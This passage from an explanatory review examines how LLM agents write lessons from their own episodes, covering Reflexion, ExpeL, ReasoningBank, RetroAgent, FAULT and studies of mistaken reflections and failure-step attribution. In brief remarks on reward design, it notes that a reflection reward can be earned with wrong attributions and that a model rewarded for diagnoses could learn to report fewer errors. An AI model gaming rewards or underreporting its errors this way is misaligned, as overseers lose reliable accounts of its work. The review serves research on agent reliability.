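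A lesson writer with only one episode has no others over which luck could average out. Unless the harness supplies one, it also has no baseline for judging whether a success was better than usual. Its update is also larger and harder to reverse than a REINFORCE update. In the example, REINFORCE changed each action's probability by about one percentage point, and a later episode could move it back. Later episodes don't automatically adjust a written lesson.

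The lesson writer does have knowledge from outside the episode. A numerical learner starting from nothing would need many attempts to discover that an expired login blocks a form. A language model can read "session expired" in the error message and already knows what a session is. Reflexion and its successors rely on this knowledge when they use written feedback instead of updating the weights. Minsky would have found this approach reasonable. He doubted that statistical learning should be central to intelligent machines, because a more intelligent learner should more often learn something definite from one experience. He made an exception for truly statistical environments, where a learner has to average.

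The five-step example is such an environment. Suppose the lesson writer knows that only step 3 matters. After one success, the chance that the agent made the better choice at that step is only two in three, because A leads to success twice as often as B. A rule to repeat that choice will be wrong a third of the time, even though it names the right step. Background knowledge can prevent many misattributed failures, but it helps with luck only if it also includes some information about the odds of success.

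### Training a model to diagnose its own episodes

Several projects in 2026 combined the two approaches. They had a model explain its episodes in words and used rewards from many episodes to improve the explanations or decide how much they should count. All the models were small by current standards, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may explain their episodes better.

The weakest check on the explanation is in RetroAgent. After each episode, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, have the model estimate how much of the task it completed, predict whether it succeeded, and write a lesson. In the version that trains this reflection, the reward depends on whether the success prediction was correct:

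$$R_{\text{reflect}} = R_{\text{ext}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{prediction} = \text{outcome}\}$$

Here $R_{\text{ext}}$ is the task's own reward, and the last factor is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A model can earn the full reward while attributing the outcome to the wrong action, because the formula has no term for whether the attribution is correct.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agents' success rate rose from 66.9% with GRPO to 78.9% with untrained reflection and 82.3% with trained reflection. But when the trained model could also compare its attempt with an earlier one, it predicted outcomes most accurately but bought the right product only 77.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it was inferring the outcome from the differences between the attempts instead of learning to judge each attempt on its own.

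They also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check the lessons that the untrained reflection wrote:

| Lesson written from | Hallucinated, after a failure | Hallucinated, after a success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Two attempts with opposite outcomes | 3.8% | 11.9% |

Comparing attempts reduced the errors, and lessons from successes were worse in both cases. These figures probably exclude superstitious lessons that are wrong only about the cause.

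RetroAgent keeps a running average of how often episodes succeed after the agent reads each lesson. It doesn't subtract the success rate without the lesson, so a useless lesson on an easy task can earn a high score. It also favours lessons that few episodes have tried, which counters the hot stove effect by giving a lesson with an unlucky start another chance. On WebShop, choosing lessons by relevance and past success alone lowered the success rate from 74.7% to 69.5%, while adding the preference for rarely tried lessons raised it to 78.6%. The 69.5% figure varied widely across three runs, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

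In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent tests its diagnosis of a failure by acting on it. The agent names the earliest turn that went wrong and writes a short remark. The harness returns the task to that turn, and the agent tries again with the remark in its prompt. The reward for this reflection is the discounted return of the new attempt, or zero if that attempt fails. If the retry succeeds, the actions before the named turn share the credit, but the failed attempt's actions from that turn onwards do not.

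In Minesweeper, the trained agent succeeded within three attempts in 78.1% of games, compared with 61.5% when it always restarted from the beginning. Removing only the written remark reduced its success rate to 50.5%. Restarting from random turns produced fewer useful comparisons than full restarts, which suggests that the agent named turns better than chance. Guo and colleagues did not check the named turns against known causes, and they acknowledge that naming the wrong turn can make the retry less effective.

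A single successful retry is weak evidence that the agent diagnosed its failure correctly. Suppose the agent in the five-step example fails after choosing B at step 3. If its reflection correctly identifies step 3 as the mistake, the agent retries from there with the advice to choose A and succeeds 80% of the time. If the reflection wrongly identifies step 2, the agent retries from step 2, tosses the coin again at step 3, and succeeds 60% of the time. It would take about 40 retries of each kind to separate these success rates by two standard errors. Training provides that many retries, but a lesson writer that sees one successful retry has too little data to distinguish the two diagnoses this way.

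FAULT, the method that Zhu and colleagues introduce, converts diagnoses into penalties for particular steps. It works as follows:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads early attempts and lists each error with its type, its step and an exact quotation from that step. A check discards any error whose quotation does not match the record.
2. The agent's own model learns to write diagnoses in the same form, and from then on it diagnoses its own attempts.
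3. A statistical model compares successes and failures on the same task and estimates how strongly each type of error goes with failure. This gives the error type a price, which is zero if the errors are not associated with failure.
4. The harness calculates a total penalty for the attempt and divides it among the steps in proportion to the prices of their errors.

If $P$ is the total penalty and $h_t$ is the sum of the prices at step $t$, the penalty at that step is

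$$\delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

If an attempt has an error weighted 1 in step 3 and another weighted 0.5 in step 7, step 3 receives two thirds of the penalty and step 7 receives one third. The total penalty is small enough that steps in a successful attempt always score higher than those in a failed one. The model receives no direct reward for its diagnoses, so it can't learn to avoid penalties by reporting fewer errors.

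The quotation check confirms that a reported event happened, and 95.4% of the stronger model's reported errors passed it. Only the penalties assigned to errors, which are estimated by averaging over many episodes, show whether such events tend to accompany failure. The penalties still measure association, so a harmless error that often occurs alongside a serious one could be assigned part of that error's penalty.

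On 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, the larger of two FAULT models succeeded 91.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO and 71.6% for GRPO starting from the same diagnosis-trained model. A version of FAULT that kept its initial prices reached 89.6%, so continually updating them added little. On short search questions, the larger FAULT model did slightly worse than both GiGPO and GRPO. Zhu and colleagues think detailed credit matters more in long episodes, where more steps could have caused a failure.

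The diagnoses were unreliable. Before reinforcement learning began, 81% of the errors the agent's model reported were on the stronger model's list, but it found only 56% of the errors on that list. It located the main error to within two steps 48% of the time. In a later test on 300 failed attempts, another language model marked the decisive mistake in each. FAULT put its largest penalty on that step in 82 cases, compared with 21 for GiGPO. Nobody knew the true cause of those failures, so the 82 matches show only that two models agreed, and both could have picked the same wrong step.

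## Agents that write lessons: Reflexion, ExpeL and ReasoningBank, 2023 to 2025

The best-known agents that write lessons involve no training. Four such designs appeared between 2023 and 2025: Reflexion, ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. Each improved scores on standard benchmarks, though not on every one. They differ in how much evidence they base a lesson on and how they handle it afterwards, so they are prone to different errors.

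### Reflexion: a post-mortem after each failure

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the agent's work among an actor, which attempts the task, an evaluator, which scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model, which writes the lessons. They work in a loop:

1. The actor attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. If the attempt passes, the loop ends.
3. If it fails, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It then writes a paragraph on what went wrong and what to do instead.
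4. The harness adds this reflection to a buffer that holds one to three of them, and drops the oldest when the buffer is full.
5. The environment resets, and the actor tries the same task again with the buffer in its prompt.

Shinn and colleagues recognised that step 3 requires credit assignment. They expected the model to infer which action had led to later mistakes and to name the action it should have taken instead.

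The feedback the agent received varied by task and was most detailed for programming. The agent wrote up to six small tests for its own code and saw which ones failed. For programs written in Rust, the compiler also supplied detailed error messages. In HotPotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the agent learned only whether its answer was correct. The household tasks of ALFWorld signalled only completion, so a simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent had taken more than 30 actions or had kept repeating one action and getting the same response.

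The Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds. This was 22 percentage points better than the same agent restarting without reflections, which stopped improving after six or seven rounds. On 100 HotPotQA questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when it had to search for the facts, and from 68% to 80% when it received the relevant text. Without reflections, the agent didn't correct any of its wrong answers by retrying.

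With Reflexion, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. Shinn and colleagues traced the fall to the tests the agent wrote for itself. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. The agent stops revising as soon as its tests pass, so it left these errors in place. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were correct, and the self-reflection model was asked to explain a bug that did not exist. Shinn and colleagues thought this did less harm than a false pass, because the agent could notice that the test was wrong and keep its program.

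They also removed parts of the design on 50 hard Rust problems:

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Eight points amounts to only four problems, so the differences are uncertain. They suggest that reflections help when the model has some evidence of what failed, and may do harm when it has to guess.

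Reflections barely helped on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving or writing useful reflections.

### Wrong diagnoses before a success

One example reflection in Shinn and colleagues' paper does not fit the log printed beside it. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up a mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch the lamp on from there, but nothing happened. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also wrote that the lamp was on desk 1.

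On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and then switched on the lamp. It succeeded because this time it used the lamp in the right place. The caption still repeats the explanation about search order.

In another printed example, the agent's reflection recommends the step that had produced the wrong answer. The question was which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for. The agent looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, and answered with his role, although Kaye was not in the film's cast list, which it had just read. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye. The second attempt succeeded because the agent looked up Sam Kelly, who was on the list.

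In both examples, the second attempt succeeded even though the reflection was mistaken, but two examples can't show how common such errors are. The mug reflection made a false causal claim, but it was useful because it also recorded a fact about the room.

A false reflection in the original design can do only limited damage, because it applies to one task and soon leaves the buffer, but it can still waste every retry of that task. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found agents that kept acting on the same mistaken reflections across attempts. The design remains in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version for household devices that keeps at most three reflections.

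### ExpeL: comparing attempts and voting on rules

Reflexion's lessons don't carry over to new tasks. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) wanted rules that would carry over, and they based them on more than one episode.

The agent first works through a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry each failed task up to three times, and stores every trajectory, successful or not. A stronger model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, then reads the stored trajectories in two kinds of batches. One kind pairs a failure with a success on the same task. The other groups successes from four or eight different tasks, and GPT-4 looks for good practices they share.

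After each batch, GPT-4 can make up to four changes to a running list of rules, which Zhao and colleagues call insights:

| Operation | When the prompt tells GPT-4 to use it | Effect on the rule's count |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The rule is new and relevant to other tasks | Starts at 2 |
| Edit | The rule could be more general or otherwise better | +1 |
| Upvote | The rule is strongly relevant to the task | +1 |
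| Downvote | The rule contradicts or duplicates another | −1 |

If a rule has received $u$ upvotes, $e$ edits and $d$ downvotes, its count is

$$c = 2 + u + e - d$$

and the harness deletes the rule when $c$ reaches 0. Two downvotes are enough to delete a new rule, but one with three upvotes needs five. When the agent later faces an unfamiliar task, it gets the whole list in its prompt, along with a few successful trajectories from similar tasks.

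Zhao and colleagues added the counts because even a successful trajectory can contain poor choices that mislead GPT-4. But the votes are a model's judgements about further trajectories. The agent never runs a task with and without a rule to see whether the rule changes the outcome. A rule can gain a vote because it is relevant to a task, or lose one because it duplicates another rule, regardless of whether it works.

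Comparing a failure with a success gives GPT-4 more to work with than a single trajectory, but it can still favour a false rule. In the nightly export example, suppose tool A fails by chance, the agent's reflection blames the tool, and the agent uses tool B for every retry. Tool B succeeds 60% of the time, so the chance of at least one success in three retries is

$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$$

GPT-4 will therefore nearly always receive a pair in which tool A failed and tool B succeeded on the same task. "Use tool B for exports" would be a natural rule to add. The rule could then gain more votes from the batches of successes, because they leave out every export on which tool B failed.

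Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always produce the same result, and replaced WebShop's randomly drawn prices with averages. This rules out failures like tool A's, though an agent can still guess correctly for a bad reason.

ExpeL worked well in those environments. On HotPotQA, it succeeded in 39% of tasks, compared with 28% for ReAct, a basic agent that writes down a thought before each action. On ALFWorld, it succeeded in 59% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 40% for ReAct and 54% for Reflexion after three retries. Using the rules alone, ExpeL succeeded in 50% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 55% when it retrieved similar successful trajectories without any rules.

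Zhao and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the agent's reflections, written during the retries, on why it had failed. With these added to the same trajectories, ExpeL's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 39% to 29%, which removed almost all of its advantage over ReAct. The researchers suspected that hallucinations in some of the reflections had misled GPT-4, but they did not check the reflections for wrong causes, so the drop may have had another explanation.

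### Agent Workflow Memory: learning from successes alone

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent store routines, or workflows, for using websites. Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps, such as typing a place name into a search box and pressing a button. They prompted the model to replace specific values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" became "{product-name}".

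One version of the agent derives its workflows from human-annotated examples before it starts work. The other has no examples and learns as it goes. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. It extracts one or more workflows only from trajectories it judges successful, and adds them to the prompt for the next task. Wang and colleagues describe no rule for removing a workflow that later proves useless.

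The second version completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which uses simulated websites, compared with 23.5% for the strongest earlier agent without human-written instructions for those sites. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, the version that learned as it went did at least as well on unfamiliar websites as the version with annotated examples. On familiar websites, it chose the right step slightly less often (43.6% against 45.1%). Wang and colleagues say that the judge sometimes accepts wrong trajectories, which can yield incorrect workflows.

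A successful trajectory can also contain steps that did nothing. Wang and colleagues compared the model's workflows with workflows that a simple program copied from successful trajectories, removing only actions that could not run. The copied workflows sometimes included unnecessary steps, and agents followed them. Agents had almost the same success rate on WebArena with either kind, 35.6% with copied workflows and 35.5% with the model's, but they took 6.3 steps per task with copied workflows and 5.9 with the model's.

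### ReasoningBank: one instruction for success, another for failure

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, argued that an agent that learns only from successes discards much of its experience. Their agent writes lessons after both successes and failures, using different instructions for each.

When a task ends, the same model that powers the agent acts as a judge, reading the trajectory and labelling it a success or a failure. After a success, the lesson writer is told to analyse why the attempt worked and summarise strategies for other tasks. After a failure, Ouyang and colleagues write, the instruction "requires reflecting on the causes of failure and articulating lessons or preventive strategies". Each episode can yield up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The harness adds them to the store without merging or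 deleting anything. For a new task, it finds the most similar earlier task and puts that task's lessons in the prompt. The agent is also instructed to consider at each step whether to use them.

The instruction for failures is written as if the agent needs to change its behavior. That is reasonable after the agent misreads a page. But after tool A's one bad night in the export example, there is nothing to prevent, so any preventive strategy would be superstitious. The instruction allows at most three lessons, so the writer could in principle produce none. A capable model may also recognize that a failure calls for no change. In Nakayashiki's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance". The instruction for successes is written as if the agent's strategy caused the result, so a lucky success will tend to produce a strategy too.

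The judge adds another source of error. On the shopping tasks in WebArena, it labelled only 72.7% of outcomes correctly, so more than a quarter of the episodes would get the wrong instruction. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges of varying accuracy. Success rates were similar for judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and highest with a perfect judge. They concluded that the method tolerates a noisy judge. The result may also mean that much of the benefit comes from parts of the lessons that don't depend on the outcome, such as where a website keeps its order history.

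ReasoningBank improved results with all three models that Ouyang and colleagues tested on 684 WebArena tasks:

| | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%. These are the original results, and other researchers have since re-evaluated both memory methods.

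The evidence that lessons from failures help is weaker. On the 187 shopping tasks, ReasoningBank succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The difference is six tasks, which chance variation between runs could produce. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%, a difference of four tasks.

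More lessons weren't better either. The agent completed 49.7% of the shopping tasks with lessons from one earlier task in the prompt, but 44.4% with lessons from four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons introduced conflicts or noise. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out that the store of lessons keeps growing.

An extended version of ReasoningBank makes five attempts at each task, then prompts the lesson writer to compare them, looking for strategies that consistently led to success and for reasons why some attempts failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the success rate on WebArena from 48.8% to 51.8%. Comparing five attempts can reveal a lucky success that would go unnoticed with only one. But all five have the same earlier lessons in their prompts. If a stored lesson is to reload every page, the agent may reload in all five attempts, and comparing them won't show that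 reloading is useless.

### Where false lessons can enter

The designs differ in what they require before storing a lesson and in what can remove it later. The table describes the version of Agent Workflow Memory that learns while performing tasks.

| | What decides success | Episodes behind a lesson | Comparison | How a lesson can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Fixed rule, correct answer, the agent's own tests or a model | One failure | None required | Newer reflections push it out |
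| ExpeL | The benchmark's scoring | One failure and one success, or four to eight successes | Failed and successful attempts at the same task | A model's downvotes bring its count to 0 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | A model | One success | None | No removal rule |
| ReasoningBank | The agent's own model | One success or failure | None in the basic version, five attempts in the extended one | No removal rule |

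Reflexion and ReasoningBank are the most vulnerable to misattributed failures because they can draw a lesson from a single failed trajectory. ExpeL compares a failed attempt with a successful one, which helps because an action that appears in both can't by itself explain the failure. But two attempts at a long task may differ in a dozen actions, and comparing them can't show which one mattered. Agent Workflow Memory avoids the problem by ignoring failures, but it also learns nothing from them.

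Lucky successes have little effect on Reflexion's memory, because the loop ends at the first success without writing anything. They are a greater problem for Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which can turn one success into a lasting lesson. When ExpeL learns from a batch of successes, a practice has to recur before it looks common, which gives some protection against a freak result but none against a useless habit that the agent follows on every task.

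Agents over-generalize partly because their prompts ask for general lessons. ExpeL's prompt forbids any mention of the particular attempts because every rule should be "generally applicable". ReasoningBank's prompt asks for lessons that are not tied to specific websites or queries. An accurate note that tool A failed on one file with a corrupted row would break both instructions, while "export tools can be unreliable, so prepare an alternative" would satisfy them. The designers had good reason to request general lessons, since a note about one file rarely helps with the next task, but one episode, or even eight, gives little evidence of where a rule stops applying.

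### Why write lessons at all

The argument for these designs starts from how little a reward reveals. A result of success or failure carries at most one bit of information. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, one of them is wrong, and the environment is deterministic. Identifying the wrong step takes

$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits}$$

so a learner that sees only results needs up to five further attempts, even if it could rule out half of the remaining steps each time. If it corrects one step at a time, it needs between ten and eleven attempts on average. An informative error message can identify the step immediately, and a written lesson can pass on both the diagnosis and the remedy.

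Shinn and colleagues similarly argued for text over numerical rewards because a reflection can recommend a particular change of action and a person can read it. Zhao and colleagues added that a user can inspect and delete a harmful rule, which is much harder with a habit stored in a model's weights. Neither method needs access to those weights, so both work with commercial models. The extra processing can also be small, as ReasoningBank increased the text the models processed per task by only about 4%.

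In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the date of their first purchase from an online shop. An agent without memory reads the table of recent orders and gives the wrong date, but an agent with a lesson directing it to the full order history finds the right one. The same lesson would help with later questions about old orders.

An experiment on HotPotQA offers some evidence that a written reflection helps an agent more than the record of its last attempt alone. Shinn and colleagues gave one agent its most recent trajectory and another both the trajectory and a reflection. The second agent's accuracy was eight points higher. But the benefit depends on the model that writes the reflection. StarChat-beta, a weak open model, scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

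The case is strongest when the cause of a failure is visible in the trajectory and will still be there next time. ALFWorld fits well because its rooms reset to the same state, so a lamp on desk 1 will be there again, while Tool A's chance failures don't fit.

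## Failures blamed on the wrong cause, and failures that never happened

Dixit and colleagues examined old Reflexion logs and found ALFWorld agents that seemed to have lost track of their task, even though they read the same task description before every attempt. After a failure, these agents wrote confident plans for fetching the wrong object, and they kept doing so attempt after attempt. The researchers call this memory confabulation, after the psychological term for mistaking something one has made up for something one has observed.

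### A mug remembered as a tomato

The logs cover 134 household tasks, with up to 15 attempts at each. The agent ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was several generations old by 2026. It failed at least once in 50 of the tasks, and so wrote at least one reflection for each of those.

Dixit and colleagues count a reflection as false if it doesn't mention the object that the task is about. For a task $\tau$ and a reflection $r$, the condition is

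$$\text{obj}(\tau) \notin r$$

This catches only gross errors. A reflection that names the mug but blames the wrong action would pass.

They also measured how often an agent repeated itself, using a score they call the Reflection Repetition Rate:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{number of reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{number of reflections} - 1}$$

Two reflections count as near copies if a text-matching program rates their similarity at 0.85 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's score is the number of near copies divided by the number of reflections, excluding the first, which has nothing to copy. An agent with 14 reflections, seven of them near copies, would score 7/13, or 0.54. The researchers call a memory frozen when the score is 0.5 or higher.

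The agent's memory froze in 16 of the 50 tasks (32%). The agent wrote 121 reflections on those tasks, and none named the right object. In one task, it had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In some other tasks, it remembered the right destination but the wrong object.

The frozen tasks took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest. This doesn't show that repetition caused the delay, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection has had no chance to repeat itself.

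### Whether the false reflections did any harm

Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with the same model, wiping its memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, although they had taken seven and eight trials with memory. It failed each of the other 14 tasks ten times in a row. The researchers concluded that false reflections had blocked the agent on the two tasks it solved, and that the other 14 were too hard for the model with or without memory.

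The conclusion about the 14 depends on whether the original agent ever solved them, and the paper is inconsistent on this. The text and the summary row of the main table both report that the agent solved none of the 16 tasks, and the text specifies that this was within ten attempts. But the same table lists how many trials the original agent needed to solve each task. The numbers run from 2 to 14, and 12 of the 16 are below ten. They add up to 121, the total number of reflections, so each one probably counts the failures before a success. Shinn and colleagues' agent left only four of the 134 tasks unsolved, which also suggests that it eventually solved most of these 16.

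If it did, the result supports the opposite conclusion. The original agent would have solved ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks within ten attempts with its memory, and the rerun solved none of them without it. The reflections would have been useful even though none of them named the right object.

That would be strange, and a clerical error could explain it. Dixit and colleagues took the correct objects from the names of game files and the reflections from the older logs. If the two lists were matched incorrectly, nearly every reflection would appear to be about some other task. The paper describes no check for this. But some reflections had the right destination, which a mismatch would produce only by coincidence.

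The two tasks that the agent solved without memory are also weak evidence that the reflections did harm. Every agent begins its first attempt with no reflections, so wiping them can't explain a success on that attempt. The successes do show that the model could solve these tasks. False reflections may therefore have contributed to the original agent's long run of failures, since they were in its prompt for nearly all of it, but there are only two such tasks.

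### Pass-or-fail feedback as the cause

A verdict of "failed" doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Dixit and colleagues argue that the model fills this gap with a plausible story, which then becomes its memory. They support the argument by comparing four sets of tasks from the Reflexion logs:

| Tasks | Feedback | Cases counted as frozen |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
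| HotPotQA (questions) | Right or wrong | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The explanation is plausible, but the table gives it little support. The HotPotQA figure counts the questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, which doesn't measure repetition. The difference between ALFWorld and HumanEval is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could easily account for it. WebShop differs clearly from HumanEval, but shopping differs from programming in many ways besides the feedback.

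The researchers also misread their own scores in places. At one point they cite WebShop's average repetition score among frozen cases, 0.83, as the share of wrong answers that the agent later corrected, which is close to the opposite of what the score means.

The WebShop reflections themselves are better evidence. In 121 of the 218 reflections from the frozen cases, the agent wrote that it had chosen the wrong item but not whether the size, colour or price was wrong. Such a note is little help to the agent on its next attempt.

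A fairer comparison changes the feedback and keeps the task the same. Shinn and colleagues did this in their Rust test. The agent solved eight more of the 50 problems when it had test results to reflect on, as Dixit and colleagues would predict.

### Extracting the failed actions by program

A program can identify what failed so that the model doesn't have to guess. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" when an action is impossible. Dixit and colleagues wrote a parser that collects every action that got this response, along with any action the agent kept repeating. The harness then puts the list in the reflection prompt, and the model has to explain each listed failure without inventing its own interpretation.

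With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the repetition score fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, two of which it had already solved with no memory.

In the third task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. Because of its old reflections, it had kept going to places from a different room layout. When the parser picked out the action that had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and found one. It had failed the same task without memory, and also with a simpler remedy in which the model itself had to quote the failed step before planning.

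The new prompt probably accounts for much of the rise from 0% to 86%. It repeats the task description and instructs the model to name the exact objects, so the model would have to ignore both to leave the mug out of its reflection. The parser may have contributed very little to the rise.

A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, didn't need the parser to remember its task. With ordinary Reflexion, it named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two of the 16 tasks, so knowing which object to fetch is evidently only a small part of the work. It also failed in a new way. It wrote its reflections as numbered plans, and in one task it then issued lines of planning text as if they were actions. The environment returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine consecutive trials.

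On the four HumanEval problems with frozen memories, the parser extracted the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four both before and afterwards, though it gained one problem and lost another. The average repetition score fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt and wrote no reflections on them. The scores on the other two rose from 0.50 each to 0.75 and 1.00.

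Giving a lesson writer the action that failed takes little effort and may well prevent some invented diagnoses. In these experiments, it changed the agent's written lessons far more than its ability to do the tasks.

### Blaming the last thing that went wrong

Detailed feedback can also point to the wrong place, because an error message appears where the problem shows up, and the mistake may have happened much earlier. In Othello, for example, players take turns placing discs and flipping their opponent's. Beginners like to flip as many discs as they can, but experienced players try to keep plenty of moves available, because a player who runs out near the end has to pass while the opponent fills the board.

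In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had four kinds of learning agent, including ReasoningBank, play a small version of Othello and two other games. Each agent played 128 games. In its 50th game of Othello, the ReasoningBank agent twice had to pass near the end because it had no legal move, and it lost 12 discs to 24. In its reflection, the agent noted the forced passes and some moves that had let the opponent take the corners, but it didn't trace the passes back to the earlier choices that had left it without a legal move. In the 51st game it had to pass at the same two steps and lost 11 to 25.

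"I ran out of moves" is true, but the agent can't use that lesson, because by then it has nothing left to decide. To draw an accurate lesson, the agent would have had to identify a move from the middle of the game and explain how that move left it fewer choices later.

The agent already knew the right principle. Late in the 51st game, it wrote that the important question was which move would let it keep playing after the opponent's best reply. In a game where the player places walls to trap a cat, Guo and colleagues found the same gap between knowing a principle and applying it. One agent had a note to close off escape routes early, but it still waited until the cat was next to the edge. After losing, it added to its notes, then lost the next game in much the same way.

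People who played the same games improved more steadily. Of the 11 who played Othello, 10 made better decisions in critical positions by the end, and 7 became better at keeping moves available. But the median player won none of the first 10 games or the last 10.

The explanation for the agents' failures comes from reading selected games. The claim that earlier moves caused the forced passes is reasonable given how Othello works, but Guo and colleagues didn't test it in these games by returning to an earlier position and trying a different move.

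### How often models find the decisive step

Other researchers have measured how well models locate mistakes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures by teams of language-model agents, and three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each one. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the benchmark uses the earliest:

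$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting the mistake at step } t \text{ leads to success}\,\}$$

The three experts worked this out from the logs, without rerunning anything. It took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

With its best method for each task, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Choosing a step at random would have been right 19% of the time on the shorter runs and 4% on the longer ones, or just under 12% on average. In runs of more than 90 steps, every method scored close to zero.

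Zhang and colleagues also tested whether giving the model the task's correct answer helps it diagnose failures. The logs stayed the same, so this tests richer feedback directly. When GPT-4o went through the shorter runs one step at a time, the answer raised its accuracy from 15% to 26%. When it read each whole log at once, the answer made no clear difference. On the longer runs, step-by-step accuracy went from 8.8% to 7.0% with the answer, a difference of one run. So richer feedback can improve a diagnosis, but not reliably.

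Newer models do better on short runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested different methods on 126 of the shorter Who&When failures. The best method found the right step in 45% of them, compared with 12% for a random choice.

Longer runs remain difficult. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in real runs of coding, terminal and biology agents, then asked six leading models to find it:

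| | Software repair | Terminal tasks | Biology data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 28 steps | 33 steps | 10 steps |
| Least accurate model | 7.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22.7% (Qwen 3.5) | 36.8% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Most accurate model | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 32.3% (GPT-5.5) | 63.2% (GPT-5.5) |

The models often picked a step close to the mistake. On software repair, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 22% of failed runs and came within three steps in 49%. A near miss could still produce a useful lesson if the neighbouring steps belong to the same error. These scores don't measure whether a model that picks the right step also explains the mistake correctly.

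One reason for the misses is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. About 69% of reasoning errors were new, compared with 35% of faulty actions such as invalid commands. A lesson writer that blames whatever looks most obviously broken will therefore tend to blame a consequence of an earlier mistake.

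*AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its best model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether agents can trace a data problem back to its source, 60% of gpt-4o-mini's wrong answers lay on the path between the cause and the symptom. The model had traced the problem part of the way back but stopped, typically about one link short of the cause. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing the model to choose the earlier step when a later one only repeats or amplifies it.

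A model can also decline to name a cause, which is much better than recording a false lesson if the agent stores what it writes. In *DataTrace*, gpt-5-mini named no cause in 60% of episodes, but when it did name one, it was exactly right 88% of the time. At those rates, it would give a wrong diagnosis for about five in every 100 failures.

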